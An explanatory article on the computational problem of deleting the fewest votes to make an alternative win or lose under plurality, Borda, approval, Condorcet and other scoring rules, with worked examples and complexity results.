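# Optimal control by deleting votes: the fewest deletions that make a chosen alternative win or lose

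## What is the problem of deleting the fewest votes?

Optimal control by deleting votes is the problem of finding the fewest votes to remove from an election, before the count, to make a chosen alternative win or lose. The person removing the votes knows every vote and can't influence the election in any other way. The problem belongs to computational social choice, the field that studies collective decisions with the tools of computer science. Lirong Xia named it OPT-CDV in 2012, but a yes-or-no version goes back to 1992.

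The literature calls the person who deletes the votes the chair, since whoever runs an election has the best opportunity to do it. Voter suppression is the obvious real example. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, give a smaller one, in which a lecturer hands out course evaluations on a day when some malcontent students are away. The minimum number of deletions also measures how robust a result is. If deleting two votes would overturn an election with a million votes, the result is fragile, whether or not anyone means to delete them.

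### Votes, rules and a nine-vote election

An election has a set of alternatives and a list of votes. A vote (or ballot) is usually a strict ranking of all the alternatives from best to worst. A voting rule takes the list and returns the winner or winners.

Plurality gives an alternative one point for each vote that ranks it first, and the alternative with the most points wins. The Borda rule uses the whole ranking. With m alternatives, the top one gets m − 1 points, the next m − 2, and so on down to 0. Plurality and Borda are both scoring rules, meaning that the points an alternative gets from a vote depend only on its position in that vote. In approval voting, each voter instead says yes or no to every alternative, and the alternative with the most yeses wins.

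A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every rival head to head, meaning that more than half of the voters prefer it to that rival. An election has at most one Condorcet winner, and it may have none because majorities can form a cycle (a beats b, b beats c, c beats a). The "Condorcet rule" in this literature elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise elects nobody.

Here is an election small enough to check by hand:

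| Number of votes | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a over b over c |
| 3 | b over c over a |
| 2 | c over b over a |

Under plurality, a wins with 4 points, against 3 for b and 2 for c. Borda gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, so b wins with 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 points, against 8 for a and 7 for c. Alternative b is also the Condorcet winner, because five of the nine voters prefer b to a and seven prefer b to c.

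### The definition

Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, defines two versions of OPT-CDV. In the constructive version the input is a list of votes P and a favoured alternative c, and the task is to compute the smallest k such that the chair can delete k votes from P and c is then the winner. In the destructive version c is an alternative the chair dislikes, and the task is to compute the smallest k after which c is not the winner. Write r for the voting rule and P − S for the votes that remain when the chair deletes the set S. Then the two numbers are

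constructive: min { |S| : r(P − S) = {c} }

destructive: min { |S| : r(P − S) ≠ {c} }

where S may be any set of votes that leaves at least one vote in the election. Either minimum is the deletion number of c for the goal in question. If no S works, the deletion number is infinite. Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann (2018), in *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming*, turn the problem round and look for the largest set of votes the chair can keep. It comes to the same thing, since the votes kept and the votes deleted always add up to n, the number of votes.

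This definition makes three assumptions. The first, that the chair knows every vote, is the most demanding. Hemaspaandra and colleagues defend it with the example of a computer science department where, after endless discussions, most people know everyone's position. That example does not apply to a national election with a secret ballot. Their better defence is that full information is a special case of any model that allows partial information, so if the chair's problem is hard with full information, it stays hard in the more general model.

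The definition also counts every deletion as one, so no voter is harder for the chair to remove than another. The remaining voters do not change their votes in response to the deletions, and the chair cannot change anyone's vote. That restriction on the chair distinguishes control from bribery, where the attacker does change votes.

### Working out the deletion numbers

Suppose the chair of the nine-vote election wants b to win under plurality. Deleting one of the four votes for a leaves a and b tied at 3. Deleting two leaves b with 3 points and the others with 2 each, so the deletion number of b is 2. Since c has only 2 first places, a and b must each be reduced to 1 for c to win. That takes three deletions from a's voters and two from b's, so the deletion number of c is 5, more than half of the votes.

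Under Borda, votes differ in how much their removal helps. Alternative a trails b by 4 points. Removing a vote of the form b over c over a closes the gap by 2, since b loses 2 points and a loses none. Removing a vote of the form c over b over a closes it by only 1, and removing a vote that ranks a first widens it. Two deletions can therefore close the gap by at most 4, which gives a tie. Three deletions are enough, because without the three votes that rank b first, a has 8 points, b has 6 and c has 4. Deleting two of those votes and one that ranks c first also works, so more than one set of votes attains the deletion number of 3.

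To make a the Condorcet winner, the chair has to reverse its head-to-head losses to b and c. The same five voters prefer both b and c to a. Deleting one of them ties both contests at 4–4, and deleting a second lets a win both 4–3, so the deletion number is 2.

| Goal | Plurality | Borda | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a win | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Make b win | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Make c win | 5 | 6 | 6 |
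| Stop the current winner | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The sixes for c come from its contest with b. Seven voters rank b above c and two rank c above b, so six of the seven must be deleted before c leads. The number happens to be the same under Borda, because b and c are adjacent on every ballot and each vote changes the difference between their scores by one point.

Each number in the bottom row is smaller than the number of deletions needed to elect any other alternative under the same rule. It can never be larger, because electing another alternative is one way to make the current winner lose. For many rules, the fewest deletions needed for this destructive goal are also far easier to compute.

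### Ties

The bottom row of the table depends on how ties are counted. Under plurality, one deletion stops a only if a 3–3 tie with b counts as a failure for a. *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes two models. In the unique-winner model, the constructive goal requires c to win alone, and the destructive goal is met whenever c does not win alone. In the nonunique-winner model, the constructive goal is met even if c shares the win, and the destructive goal requires that c not be among the winners.

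Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick used the unique-winner model in 1992, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues kept it so that others could compare the results. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton (2012), in *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems*, call the nonunique-winner model "clearly the more natural model", partly because the unique-winner model includes a rule about ties in the definition of the chair's goal. The unique-winner model still fits the founding results on deletion, and it applies from here on unless the text states otherwise. Under this model, "wins" means wins alone, and "loses" means does not win alone.

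Whether a tie counts as a win usually changes the answer by about one vote. If it did count, b would need 1 deletion under plurality instead of 2, and a would need 2 under Borda instead of 3. The destructive goal would become harder, and stopping a from winning under plurality would take 2 deletions instead of 1. Nothing changes under the Condorcet rule, because it never produces joint winners.

"About one" is only a rule of thumb. Under plurality, accepting a tie saves one deletion for each rival whose votes the chair must reduce, so the deletion number of c drops from 5 to 3. Under approval voting, the convention can even determine whether a solution exists. Suppose each of the nine voters approves the top two alternatives in their ranking, which gives b 9 approvals, c 5 and a 4. No deletions can put a ahead of b, because every remaining voter approves b. If a tie is enough, the chair can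 delete the five voters who do not approve a, leaving a and b tied at 4.

Xia uses a third model, in which a voting rule always returns exactly one winner and so must include a way of breaking ties. The number of deletions needed to make c win then lies between the numbers for the other two models, because deletions that make c win alone also make it win under any tie-break, and deletions that make c win under a tie-break make it at least a joint winner.

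### When no deletion works

The approval example is one instance of a general obstacle. If one rival stands above c on every ballot, it still does after any deletions, so c can never win under plurality, Borda or the Condorcet rule. The rival must be the same on every ballot, since an alternative that every voter ranks second, behind different favourites, may well be the Condorcet winner. Under plurality, however, an alternative with no first places cannot win either, because it has no points and deleting votes cannot give it any.

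Conversely, if at least one ballot ranks c first, the chair can make c win under these three rules by deleting all the others, so the number of deletions needed is finite. This is why every entry in the table is finite. The destructive deletion number is infinite only if every voter ranks c first.

Whether a unanimous favourite in a plurality election has an infinite destructive deletion number depends on whether the chair may delete every vote. Xia defines voting rules only for elections with at least one vote, so the number is infinite. Hemaspaandra and colleagues allow the chair to delete all the votes, which leaves every alternative tied at zero. None then wins alone, so the number is n. The difference has no practical importance, but it matters when comparing theorems.

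### Where the problem comes from

The idea behind this literature, that computational hardness might protect elections from manipulation, appeared in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989). The paper describes a voting rule under which it is quick to find the winner but computationally hard to work out a false vote that would benefit the voter. In 1992 the same three studied interference by the chair in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* They considered seven kinds of interference, including deleting votes, and asked whether the chair could make a chosen alternative win. For vote deletion, they found this question computationally easy under plurality and hard under the Condorcet rule.

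The destructive goal came later, in a paper that Hemaspaandra and colleagues circulated in 2005 and published in a journal in 2007. They argued that a rational chair who would prefer to pick the winner might still settle for blocking one alternative, because blocking may be feasible where picking is not. Their results support this for approval voting and the Condorcet rule, where stopping an alternative by deleting votes is easy but electing one that way is hard.

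Both papers framed their problems as yes-or-no questions with a limit on the number of deletions. Xia studied the minimum itself, for deletion and several other kinds of interference at once. He wrote that, as far as he knew, researchers had studied such minima for only three kinds of strategic behaviour, none of which was vote deletion. This somewhat understates the earlier work. Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, credit a 2007 thesis by Brelsford with starting the study of control as optimisation, and Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe already had a term for rules under which the chair can quickly find the smallest successful action. Still, Bui and colleagues say that there has been very little work on optimisation in control since Brelsford.

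### What "easy" and "hard" mean

Anyone can solve the nine-vote election by hand, but with n votes there are 2ⁿ sets that the chair might delete. At 100 votes that is more than 10³⁰, far too many to try. Identical votes are interchangeable, which greatly reduces the number of cases when there are few alternatives. The nine-vote election, for example, has only 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 different remainders, including the empty one. The question is whether there is a faster method that always works.

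Complexity theorists study yes-or-no versions of this problem. The input is a list of votes, an alternative c and a number k. The constructive version, CCDV, is to decide whether deleting at most k votes can make c win, and the destructive version, DCDV, is to decide whether it can make c lose.

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The class NP, which includes P, contains the problems for which every yes answer has a proof that is quick to check. CCDV and DCDV are in NP under any voting rule that is quick to count, because a list of at most k votes to delete is such a proof, and it can be checked by deleting those votes and counting again. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Almost all computer scientists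 believe that no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm, which is equivalent to P and NP being different, but nobody has proved this. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is NP-complete.

The control literature classifies voting rules as immune, vulnerable or resistant to each type of control. A rule is immune to a type of control if the chair cannot succeed by it in any election. This is a much stronger condition than an infinite deletion number for one alternative in one election. A rule that ignores the votes and always elects the same alternative is immune to vote deletion. The table above shows that plurality, Borda and the Condorcet rule are not immune to vote deletion for either goal. A rule that is not immune is vulnerable if the yes-or-no problem is in P, and resistant if the problem is NP-hard. (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe use NP-complete instead, which is equivalent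 for the rules they study.) *Control in Computational Social Choice* lists plurality as vulnerable to vote deletion for both goals, and Borda and the Condorcet rule as resistant for the constructive goal and vulnerable for the destructive one.

Resistance gives less protection than the word suggests, because it concerns only the worst case. If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some elections, but the election a chair actually faces may still be easy. The Condorcet rule is resistant, yet computing the Condorcet number for alternative a took two lines of arithmetic above. A chair who cannot find the smallest set may also accept a slightly larger one, as Bui and colleagues emphasize.

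### From yes or no to the votes themselves

The chair wants to know the fewest votes that must be deleted to make a chosen alternative win or lose, and whose votes those are. For vote deletion, a method that decides whether a given number of deletions is enough can be used to find both.

The chair can find the deletion number by asking whether 0 deletions suffice, then 1, then 2, and so on. The first number that gets a yes is the deletion number, and if the answer is still no when only one vote would remain, the deletion number is infinite. This takes at most n questions. The chair can use fewer by starting in the middle of the range and halving it with each answer. This works because each question allows "at most k" deletions, so a yes for k is also a yes for every larger number. For a million votes, 20 questions are enough.

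Conversely, anyone who knows the deletion number can answer the yes-or-no question for any k by comparing it with k. So either both problems can be solved in polynomial time or neither can, and when CCDV is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm computes the constructive deletion number unless P = NP.

The 2012 paper by Hemaspaandra and colleagues shows how to find which votes to delete once the deletion number is known. The procedure sets the budget K to the deletion number and goes through the votes one at a time. For each vote, it checks whether the chair could still succeed if that vote were gone and only K − 1 further deletions were allowed. If so, it deletes the vote permanently and lowers K by one. Otherwise, it keeps the vote. It stops when K reaches 0. One pass is enough because a vote that is in no successful set within the budget can't be in one later, since each later deletion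 only narrows the choice.

Suppose a is the alternative that should win under Borda in the nine-vote election, with K = 3. The procedure first tries deleting one of the four votes that rank a first. Without it, a would trail b by 5 points, and two more deletions could recover only 4, so the answer is no and the vote stays. The same happens with the other three. Next, the procedure tries a vote for b over c over a. Deleting it cuts the gap to 2, which two more deletions can close, so the procedure deletes it. It then deletes the other two votes of this kind, which uses up the budget.

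If the procedure had tested c's two voters before b's, it would have deleted the first and kept the second, because with both deleted, a would trail by 2 and the one remaining deletion could only produce a tie. It would then have deleted two of b's votes to complete the set. The order of testing determines which smallest set the chair finds, but not its size.

The procedure adds at most n questions to those already used to find the number, and it works for every voting rule and for both goals. It doesn't need a quick way to count the votes, because it relies only on the answers from the yes-or-no method. Under any vulnerable rule, the chair can therefore quickly find exactly which votes to remove. This is not always true of bribery. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton construct voting rules under which it is easy to tell whether a successful bribe exists but, on a widely believed assumption,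 no fast algorithm can always find one.

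## Why is it easier to stop an alternative than to elect one?

An alternative wins alone only if it is ahead of every rival. To elect it, the chair must delete enough votes to put it ahead of all of them, but to stop it, the chair needs only one rival to catch up. This affects how many votes the chair must delete and, under many rules, how hard it is to work out which ones. Under plurality, both problems are easy to solve, so only the number of deletions differs.

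### Plurality

Let p be the alternative the chair wants to elect, and let score(x) be the number of votes that rank x first. If p has at least one first place, its constructive deletion number is

the sum of score(r) − score(p) + 1 over all rivals r with score(r) ≥ score(p).

The chair can't do better. Deletions never raise a score, so if p wins alone, p ends with at most score(p) votes and every rival with at most score(p) − 1. Each rival r that started level with p or ahead of it must therefore lose at least score(r) − score(p) + 1 votes. Each ballot has only one first place, so deleting it lowers only one candidate's score, and the chair must delete at least the sum of these losses. Deleting exactly that many votes from each of these rivals, and none from p, makes p win alone. Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues (2017), in *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial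 Voter Control in Elections*, credit Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick with showing that a simple greedy method solves the problem in linear time.

Now let d be an alternative the chair wants to stop. If d is not winning alone, the chair has nothing to do. Otherwise, let r be the runner-up. The destructive deletion number is

score(d) − score(r).

Each deletion reduces d's lead over any rival by at most one, and r is the closest rival, so d stays ahead of everyone after fewer than score(d) − score(r) deletions. Deleting that many of d's own votes produces a tie with r, which is enough to stop d.

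Hemaspaandra and colleagues call this a "dumb greedy" algorithm. When every voter ranks d first, the formula doesn't apply and the deletion number is infinite, since at least one vote must remain.

For the nine-vote election, the formulas give the numbers found earlier: 4 − 3 = 1 deletion to stop a, 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 to elect b, and (4 − 2 + 1) + (3 − 2 + 1) = 5 to elect c. The difference in deletions between stopping and electing can be much larger when there are more rivals. Suppose one alternative has 21 votes and ten others have 20 each. One deletion stops the leader, but electing one of the ten takes 11 deletions, two from the leader and one from each of the other nine.

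### Votes with different weights

In some elections, one voter's ballot counts for more than another's. Shareholders usually have one vote per share, and under a system Sweden introduced in 1866, some wealthy rural voters had thousands of votes each. In *Weighted Electoral Control*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2015) treat a ballot of weight w as w ordinary votes but count its removal as a single deletion, because a letter or a phone call costs the same whether the shareholder is large or small. In another of their examples, the research groups in a university department vote as blocks, and the head of the department schedules a meeting for a day when one group is away at a conference, which counts as one deletion however many people are in the group.

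Both plurality methods still work with weighted votes if the chair deletes the heaviest votes first. To elect p, the chair deletes the heaviest votes for each rival until that rival's total is below p's. To stop d, the chair deletes the heaviest votes for d until its total is no higher than the runner-up's.

Suppose in the nine-vote election the votes for a have weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, those for b have weights 2, 2 and 1, and those for c have weights 3 and 1. The totals are 8, 5 and 4. Deleting the vote of weight 4 leaves a with 4, which stops a and elects b. If the chair deleted a's lightest votes first, stopping a would take three deletions. Electing c takes three deletions, two from a and one from b, even if the chair deletes each rival's heaviest votes first.

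These methods depend on every deletion counting equally. If the chair had to minimise the total weight of the deleted votes, even stopping an alternative under plurality would be NP-hard. Suppose d's votes have a total weight of 2K, and its only rival has a single vote of weight K. The chair must remove a weight of at least K from d, so deleting no more than K in total means finding votes for d that weigh exactly K, half of their total. Deciding whether such votes exist is the Partition problem, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums.

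### Stopping an alternative under any scoring rule

Under unweighted plurality, all of d's votes are equally useful to delete. Under Borda, deleting one vote may reduce d's lead over a rival by several points and deleting another by only one, and the same vote may matter more for one rival than for another. In a side comment, Faliszewski and colleagues handle this by going through the rivals one by one and, for each, greedily deleting the votes whose removal helps that rival most against d.

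1. Choose a rival r. For each vote v, let g(v) be the points that v gives d minus the points it gives r. The sum of g(v) over all the votes is d's lead over r.
2. Delete votes in decreasing order of g(v) until d's lead over r is zero or less, and record the number of deletions. If this would delete every vote, record infinity.
3. Repeat for every other rival, and take the smallest number recorded.

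The proof that this is optimal has two parts. The first concerns a single rival r. Deleting a set of votes reduces d's lead over r by the sum of their values of g, so no k deletions reduce the lead more than deleting the k votes with the largest values. If d is still ahead of r after the chair deletes those, it would be ahead after any other k deletions. Step 2 therefore finds the fewest deletions that let r catch up. It records infinity only if d gets more points than r on every ballot, in which case r can never catch up.

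Second, any smallest set of deletions that stops d from winning alone leaves at least one rival with as many points as d. The set is therefore at least as large as the number recorded for that rival, which is at least the minimum in step 3. The deletions that give this minimum also stop d from winning alone, so the minimum is the deletion number.

With m alternatives and n votes, the chair has to sort n numbers m − 1 times, which is quick even for very large elections. The method also identifies which votes to delete, so the chair doesn't need to find them through a series of yes-or-no questions.

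For Borda in the nine-vote election, the alternative to stop is b, which has 12 points against 8 for a and 7 for c.

| Number of votes | Ranking | b's points minus a's | b's points minus c's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a over b over c | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | b over c over a | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | c over b over a | 1 | −1 |
| All 9 | b's total lead | 4 | 5 |

The chair can erase b's lead of 4 over a by deleting two votes worth 2 each. No vote is worth more than 1 against c, so erasing b's lead over c takes five deletions. The deletion number is the smaller of these, 2. Those two deletions leave a and b tied on 8 points, with c on 5.

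Here the runner-up needed the fewest deletions of any rival to catch up with the winner, as it always does under plurality without weights. Under Borda, another rival may need fewer. Suppose four voters rank x over y over z, one ranks z over x over y, and one ranks z over y over x. Then x has 9 points, y has 5 and z has 4. No vote puts x more than one point ahead of y, so y needs four deletions to catch up. But each of the four votes that rank x first puts x two points ahead of z, so deleting three of them is enough for z to overtake x.

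For weighted votes, the chair multiplies g(v) by the weight of the vote before sorting, and the proof is unchanged. Faliszewski and colleagues count d as stopped only if it doesn't even share the win, so the chair continues until d's lead is negative. They also prove that electing an alternative under Borda with weighted votes is NP-complete, even with three alternatives. Russell's 2007 thesis, *Complexity of control of Borda count elections*, was apparently the first work on control under Borda, and *Control in Computational Social Choice* credits it with showing that the destructive goal is easy.

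### Approval voting and the Condorcet winner

The same argument works for approval voting, and the calculation is simpler. A ballot adds 1 to d's lead over r if it approves d but not r, subtracts 1 if it approves r but not d, and otherwise leaves the lead unchanged. Each deletion therefore reduces the lead by at most 1, so the number of deletions r needs is exactly d's lead over r. The chair can't run out of suitable ballots because, as Hemaspaandra and colleagues point out, the ballots that approve d but not r create the lead. The closest rival therefore always needs the fewest deletions.

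In the approval version of the nine-vote election, b has 9 approvals, c has 5 and a has 4. Deleting the four voters who approve b but not c leaves b and c tied at 5, so b no longer wins alone. But no number of deletions can make a or c win alone.

For the Condorcet rule, a ballot is worth 1 if it ranks d above r and −1 if it ranks r above d. The total is the pairwise margin of d over r, which is the number of voters who prefer d to r minus the number who prefer r to d. To stop a Condorcet winner, the chair finds the rival it beats by the smallest margin and deletes that many voters who prefer the winner to that rival. In the nine-vote election, b beats a by 1 and c by 5, so one deletion is enough. It leaves a and b tied and no Condorcet winner, so the chair has stopped b without having to elect another alternative.

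### One inequality or many

All of these rules have the same structure. For each rival r, every vote contributes some amount to x's lead over r, and x wins alone if

the sum of these contributions over the remaining votes is greater than 0, for every rival r.

Polyakovskiy and colleagues write the winning conditions for plurality, approval voting and the Condorcet rule as one inequality for each rival. The chair must make all m − 1 inequalities true at once to elect x, but only has to make one of them false to stop x, and can try them one at a time.

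With a single inequality, one number measures how much deleting a vote helps, so the chair can sort the votes by that number and delete them from the top. With several inequalities, each vote has a separate number for each rival. The best vote to delete against one rival may not help against another, or may even hurt, so there may be no single order that works against every rival.

Electing an alternative can be easy even when several inequalities must hold, as it is under plurality. A comparison with approval voting shows why. Bui and colleagues observe that a chair who wants to elect p under approval voting should delete only ballots that do not approve p. For every rival r with at least as many approvals as p, the chair must delete at least score(r) − score(p) + 1 ballots that approve r but not p. The plurality formula adds up these same quantities, because each deleted vote lowers only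 one rival's score. Deleting an approval ballot can lower several rivals' scores at once. If the chair can succeed at all, the deletion number is therefore at least the largest of these quantities and at most their sum, and the hard part is finding its exact value.

Here is a case with six rivals, r1 to r6, and five ballots:

| Ballot | Approved alternatives |
|---|---|
| 1 | r1, r2, r3 |
| 2 | r4, r5, r6 |
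| 3 | r1, r2, r4, r5 |
| 4 | p, r3, r6 |
| 5 | p |

All seven alternatives have two approvals, so each rival must lose at least one for p to win. Deleting ballots 1 and 2 is enough. If the chair instead starts with ballot 3 because it lowers four rivals, r3 and r6 are still level with p, and the chair has to delete ballots 1 and 2 as well, for a total of three. Deleting the most useful vote first may therefore take more deletions than necessary when electing an alternative, though it is optimal for stopping one.

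Sorting also works only if the effect of deleting a vote doesn't depend on which others the chair has deleted. Kellerhals and colleagues study plurality elections in which removing one voter also removes a bundle of others, such as relatives or people whom the same speaker persuades to stay home. The chair wants to remove as few bundles as possible. If the bundles don't overlap, stopping an alternative is still easy. For each rival, the chair can rank the bundles by the number of votes they contain for the target minus the number for the rival. But electing an alternative becomes hard, because one bundle may contain votes for several rivals.

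If bundles can overlap, both goals are hard in general, even with only two alternatives and therefore only one inequality. The value of a bundle then depends on which of its voters the chair has already removed, so the bundle has no fixed place in the ranking.

### Can stopping an alternative be harder than electing it?

*Control in Computational Social Choice* includes a table of results for both goals under four rules (plurality, Borda, Condorcet and Schulze) and five kinds of control. The destructive goal is not the harder of the two in any known case. Under the Schulze rule, which compares alternatives through chains of head-to-head results, both goals are hard to achieve by deleting votes. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (2010) contains a proof that both are also hard under maximin, where an alternative's score is its worst head-to-head result.

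Two destructive control problems for the Schulze rule are still open, both about adding alternatives. The corresponding constructive problems are NP-hard, so the pattern holds however the open problems are resolved.

The pattern only separates easy problems from hard ones, so two hard problems may still differ in difficulty. The results for four rules also don't prove anything about other rules.

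Hemaspaandra and colleagues give a more general argument for every rule that always elects someone. Under such a rule, d fails to win alone exactly when some other alternative wins or shares the win. The chair can therefore find the fewest deletions that make each other alternative at least a joint winner, and take the smallest number. So if the constructive problem is easy when a shared win counts as success, the destructive problem is easy too. The argument nearly explains the pattern but doesn't settle it under the unique-winner convention.

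The argument can fail for rules that sometimes elect nobody. Suppose a rule elects a fixed alternative z unless another fixed alternative, y, is the Condorcet winner, in which case nobody wins. To elect z, the chair only has to stop y from being the Condorcet winner, which is easy. No other alternative can ever win, so the constructive problem is easy for them too. But to stop z, the chair has to make y the Condorcet winner, which is NP-hard. Nobody would adopt this rule, but it makes stopping an alternative harder than electing one, unless P = NP.

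## Under which scoring rules can the fewest deletions be found quickly?

Under any scoring rule, the chair can quickly find the fewest deletions that make an alternative lose. For making an alternative win, the difficulty depends on how many points the rule gives for each position. *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2018) classifies this problem for all "pure" scoring rules, which include plurality, Borda and the other familiar ones. The problem is easy for a short list of these rules and NP-complete for all the rest. Computer scientists call such a theorem a dichotomy because it leaves no cases of intermediate difficulty.

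### The dichotomy

A scoring rule has a list of scores for each number of alternatives. The rule is pure if each list comes from inserting one number into the previous list. Borda, for example, uses 2, 1, 0 for three alternatives and adds a 3 to get 3, 2, 1, 0 for four. *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2014) gives another example, the rule Nauru uses to elect its parliament, with scores 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A rule that used plurality for even numbers of alternatives and Borda for odd numbers would not be pure.

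The two most important families of pure rules here are t-approval and t-veto. Under t-approval, each vote gives one point to each of its top t alternatives, so plurality is 1-approval. Under t-veto, each vote gives one point to every alternative except its bottom t. More simply, each vote vetoes its bottom t alternatives, and the alternative with the fewest vetoes wins.

The chair can quickly find the fewest deletions that elect an alternative under these rules:

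| Rule | Scores | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, …, 0 | Counting |
| 2-approval | 1, 1, 0, …, 0 | Matching |
| 3-veto | 1, …, 1, 0, 0, 0 | Matching |
| Generalized 2-veto | 0, …, 0, −β, −α, with α ≥ β ≥ 0 | Greedy choice, after trying a few exceptions |
| One point up, one point down | 2, 1, …, 1, 0 | Network flow |

Generalized 2-veto includes 1-veto (β = 0) and 2-veto (α = β). Adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, gives an equivalent rule, because it never changes the winner.

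The problem is NP-complete for every other pure scoring rule, including Borda, Nauru's rule and 3-approval. Lin (2010), in *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections*, had already classified the approval and veto families, finding t-approval hard for t ≥ 3 and t-veto hard for t ≥ 4.

A small change to the scores can turn an easy problem into a hard one. The problem is easy for plurality and 2-approval, but hard for the rule that gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for the rest. It is also easy for the scores 2, 1, …, 1, 0 but hard for 3, 1, …, 1, 0. The hard cases are hard only when the number of alternatives is unlimited.

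Lin, like Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, counts a shared win as a success for the chair. The worked examples below keep to the unique-winner convention, but the methods are the same under either convention.

### Two approvals per vote

Suppose the chair wants to elect p under 2-approval. As under approval voting, the chair should delete only votes that do not approve p. p's score then stays the same, so each rival r must lose at least score(r) − score(p) + 1 approvals.

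Every vote that can still be deleted approves exactly two rivals, so we can treat the problem as one about a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining pairs of them. Each rival is a vertex, and each deletable vote is an edge between the two rivals it approves. Several edges may join the same two vertices, because several voters may approve the same pair.

An election has seven votes, which approve xy, xy, xz, yz, px, py and pz. Alternative p has 3 approvals, so each rival must end with at most 2. Each rival gets one approval from a vote that also approves p, so it can keep at most one from the other votes.

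| Rival | Approvals | Must lose | Deletable votes | Can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| y | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| z | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The deletable votes are the four edges xy, xy, xz and yz. The chair wants to keep as many of them as possible, but no vertex can keep more than one edge. The kept edges must therefore form a matching, which is a set of edges in which no two share a vertex. Any two of these four edges share a vertex, so the largest matching has one edge and the chair must delete the other three. If the chair keeps xz, for example, x and z end with 2 approvals and y with 1, so p wins alone with 3.

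Larger graphs need a matching algorithm. Suppose there are three deletable votes, wx, xy and yz, and each of the four rivals can appear in only one kept vote. A chair who starts by keeping xy can't keep either of the others. But the three votes are edges that form a path from w to z. The chair can swap the kept and deleted edges along this path, which keeps wx and yz and deletes only xy. Matching algorithms repeatedly look for a path that starts and ends at unmatched vertices and alternates between edges outside and inside the current matching. Swapping along such a path always adds one edge to the matching. When no such path exists, the matching is as large as possible. In 1965 Jack Edmonds showed how to search for these paths in polynomial time.

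In general, a rival may be able to keep more than one edge. Its allowance is score(p) − 1, minus the number of votes that approve both it and p. (If every vote for p also approves some rival, that rival's allowance is −1 and p can't win.) Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2023), in *Using Weighted Matching to Solve 2-Approval/Veto Control and Bribery*, study a similar problem in which the chair replaces votes instead of deleting them. They reduce it to ordinary matching with a construction that goes back to W. T. Tutte, which also works for deletion. If a rival is on d deletable votes and can keep only b of them, the construction replaces the rival with d copies, one for each vote, and adds d − b extra vertices, each joined to all of the copies. Some largest matching pairs every extra vertex with a copy, which leaves at most b copies for the votes.

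### Three approvals per vote

Under 3-approval, a deletable vote approves three rivals, so an edge between two vertices can no longer represent it. The chair's problem is then at least as hard as exact cover by 3-sets, a standard NP-complete problem. In exact cover by 3-sets, we are given a set of 3q elements and a list of triples of these elements, and must decide whether some q of the triples together contain every element exactly once.

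Lin shows how to turn any such list into a 3-approval election. The following version has simpler padding votes and uses the unique-winner convention.

1. Make each element an alternative, and add p, the alternative the chair wants to elect.
2. For each triple, add a vote that approves its three elements.
3. Let L be the largest number of triples that contain the same element, or 2 if that is larger. Give each element padding votes until it has L approvals. A padding vote approves one element and two fillers, which are new alternatives that no other vote approves.
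4. Add L votes that each approve p and two new fillers.

Now p and all 3q elements have L approvals each, and each filler has one. To win alone, p needs every element to lose an approval, so the chair must remove at least 3q approvals from the elements. Deleting the vote of a triple removes three, while deleting a padding vote removes only one. Deleting a vote for p removes none and means that each element must lose one more. So q deletions can succeed only if they all delete votes of triples and no two of those triples share an element, which makes the q triples an exact cover.

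Conversely, if an exact cover exists, deleting its q votes leaves every element with L − 1 approvals and p with L. The deletion number is therefore q if an exact cover exists and larger otherwise, so a fast way to compute deletion numbers would also solve exact cover quickly.

Suppose the elements are a to f and the triples are abc, cde and def. Elements c, d and e are each in two triples, so L is 2. Elements a, b and f need one padding vote each, and p gets two votes, for a total of eight. Deleting the votes for abc and def elects p, so the deletion number is 2. If the last triple is aef instead of def, any two triples share an element, so there is no exact cover. The chair then needs three deletions, such as the votes for all three triples.

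The padding votes equalise the scores without giving the chair anything useful to delete. Lin extends the proof to 4-approval and beyond by adding more fillers to each vote. Approval voting is also hard, because a voter may approve exactly three alternatives. However, Bui and colleagues show that the chair can get within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

### Why three vetoes are still easy

Under a veto rule, the only votes worth deleting are those that veto p, because deleting any other vote just removes vetoes from rivals. Each of these votes has t vetoes, one for p and t − 1 for rivals. Under 1-veto, the chair deletes them until p has the fewest vetoes. Under 2-veto, each also vetoes one rival, and counting is still enough. Under 3-veto, each also vetoes two rivals and so acts as an edge between them, and Lin again uses matching.

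Here a rival may lose too many vetoes. If p starts with v vetoes and the chair deletes j votes against it, p ends with v − j, so every rival must keep at least v − j + 1. This limits how many of the deleted votes can veto any one rival. The deletion number is the smallest j for which the graph has j edges within all these limits, and the chair finds it by checking j = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

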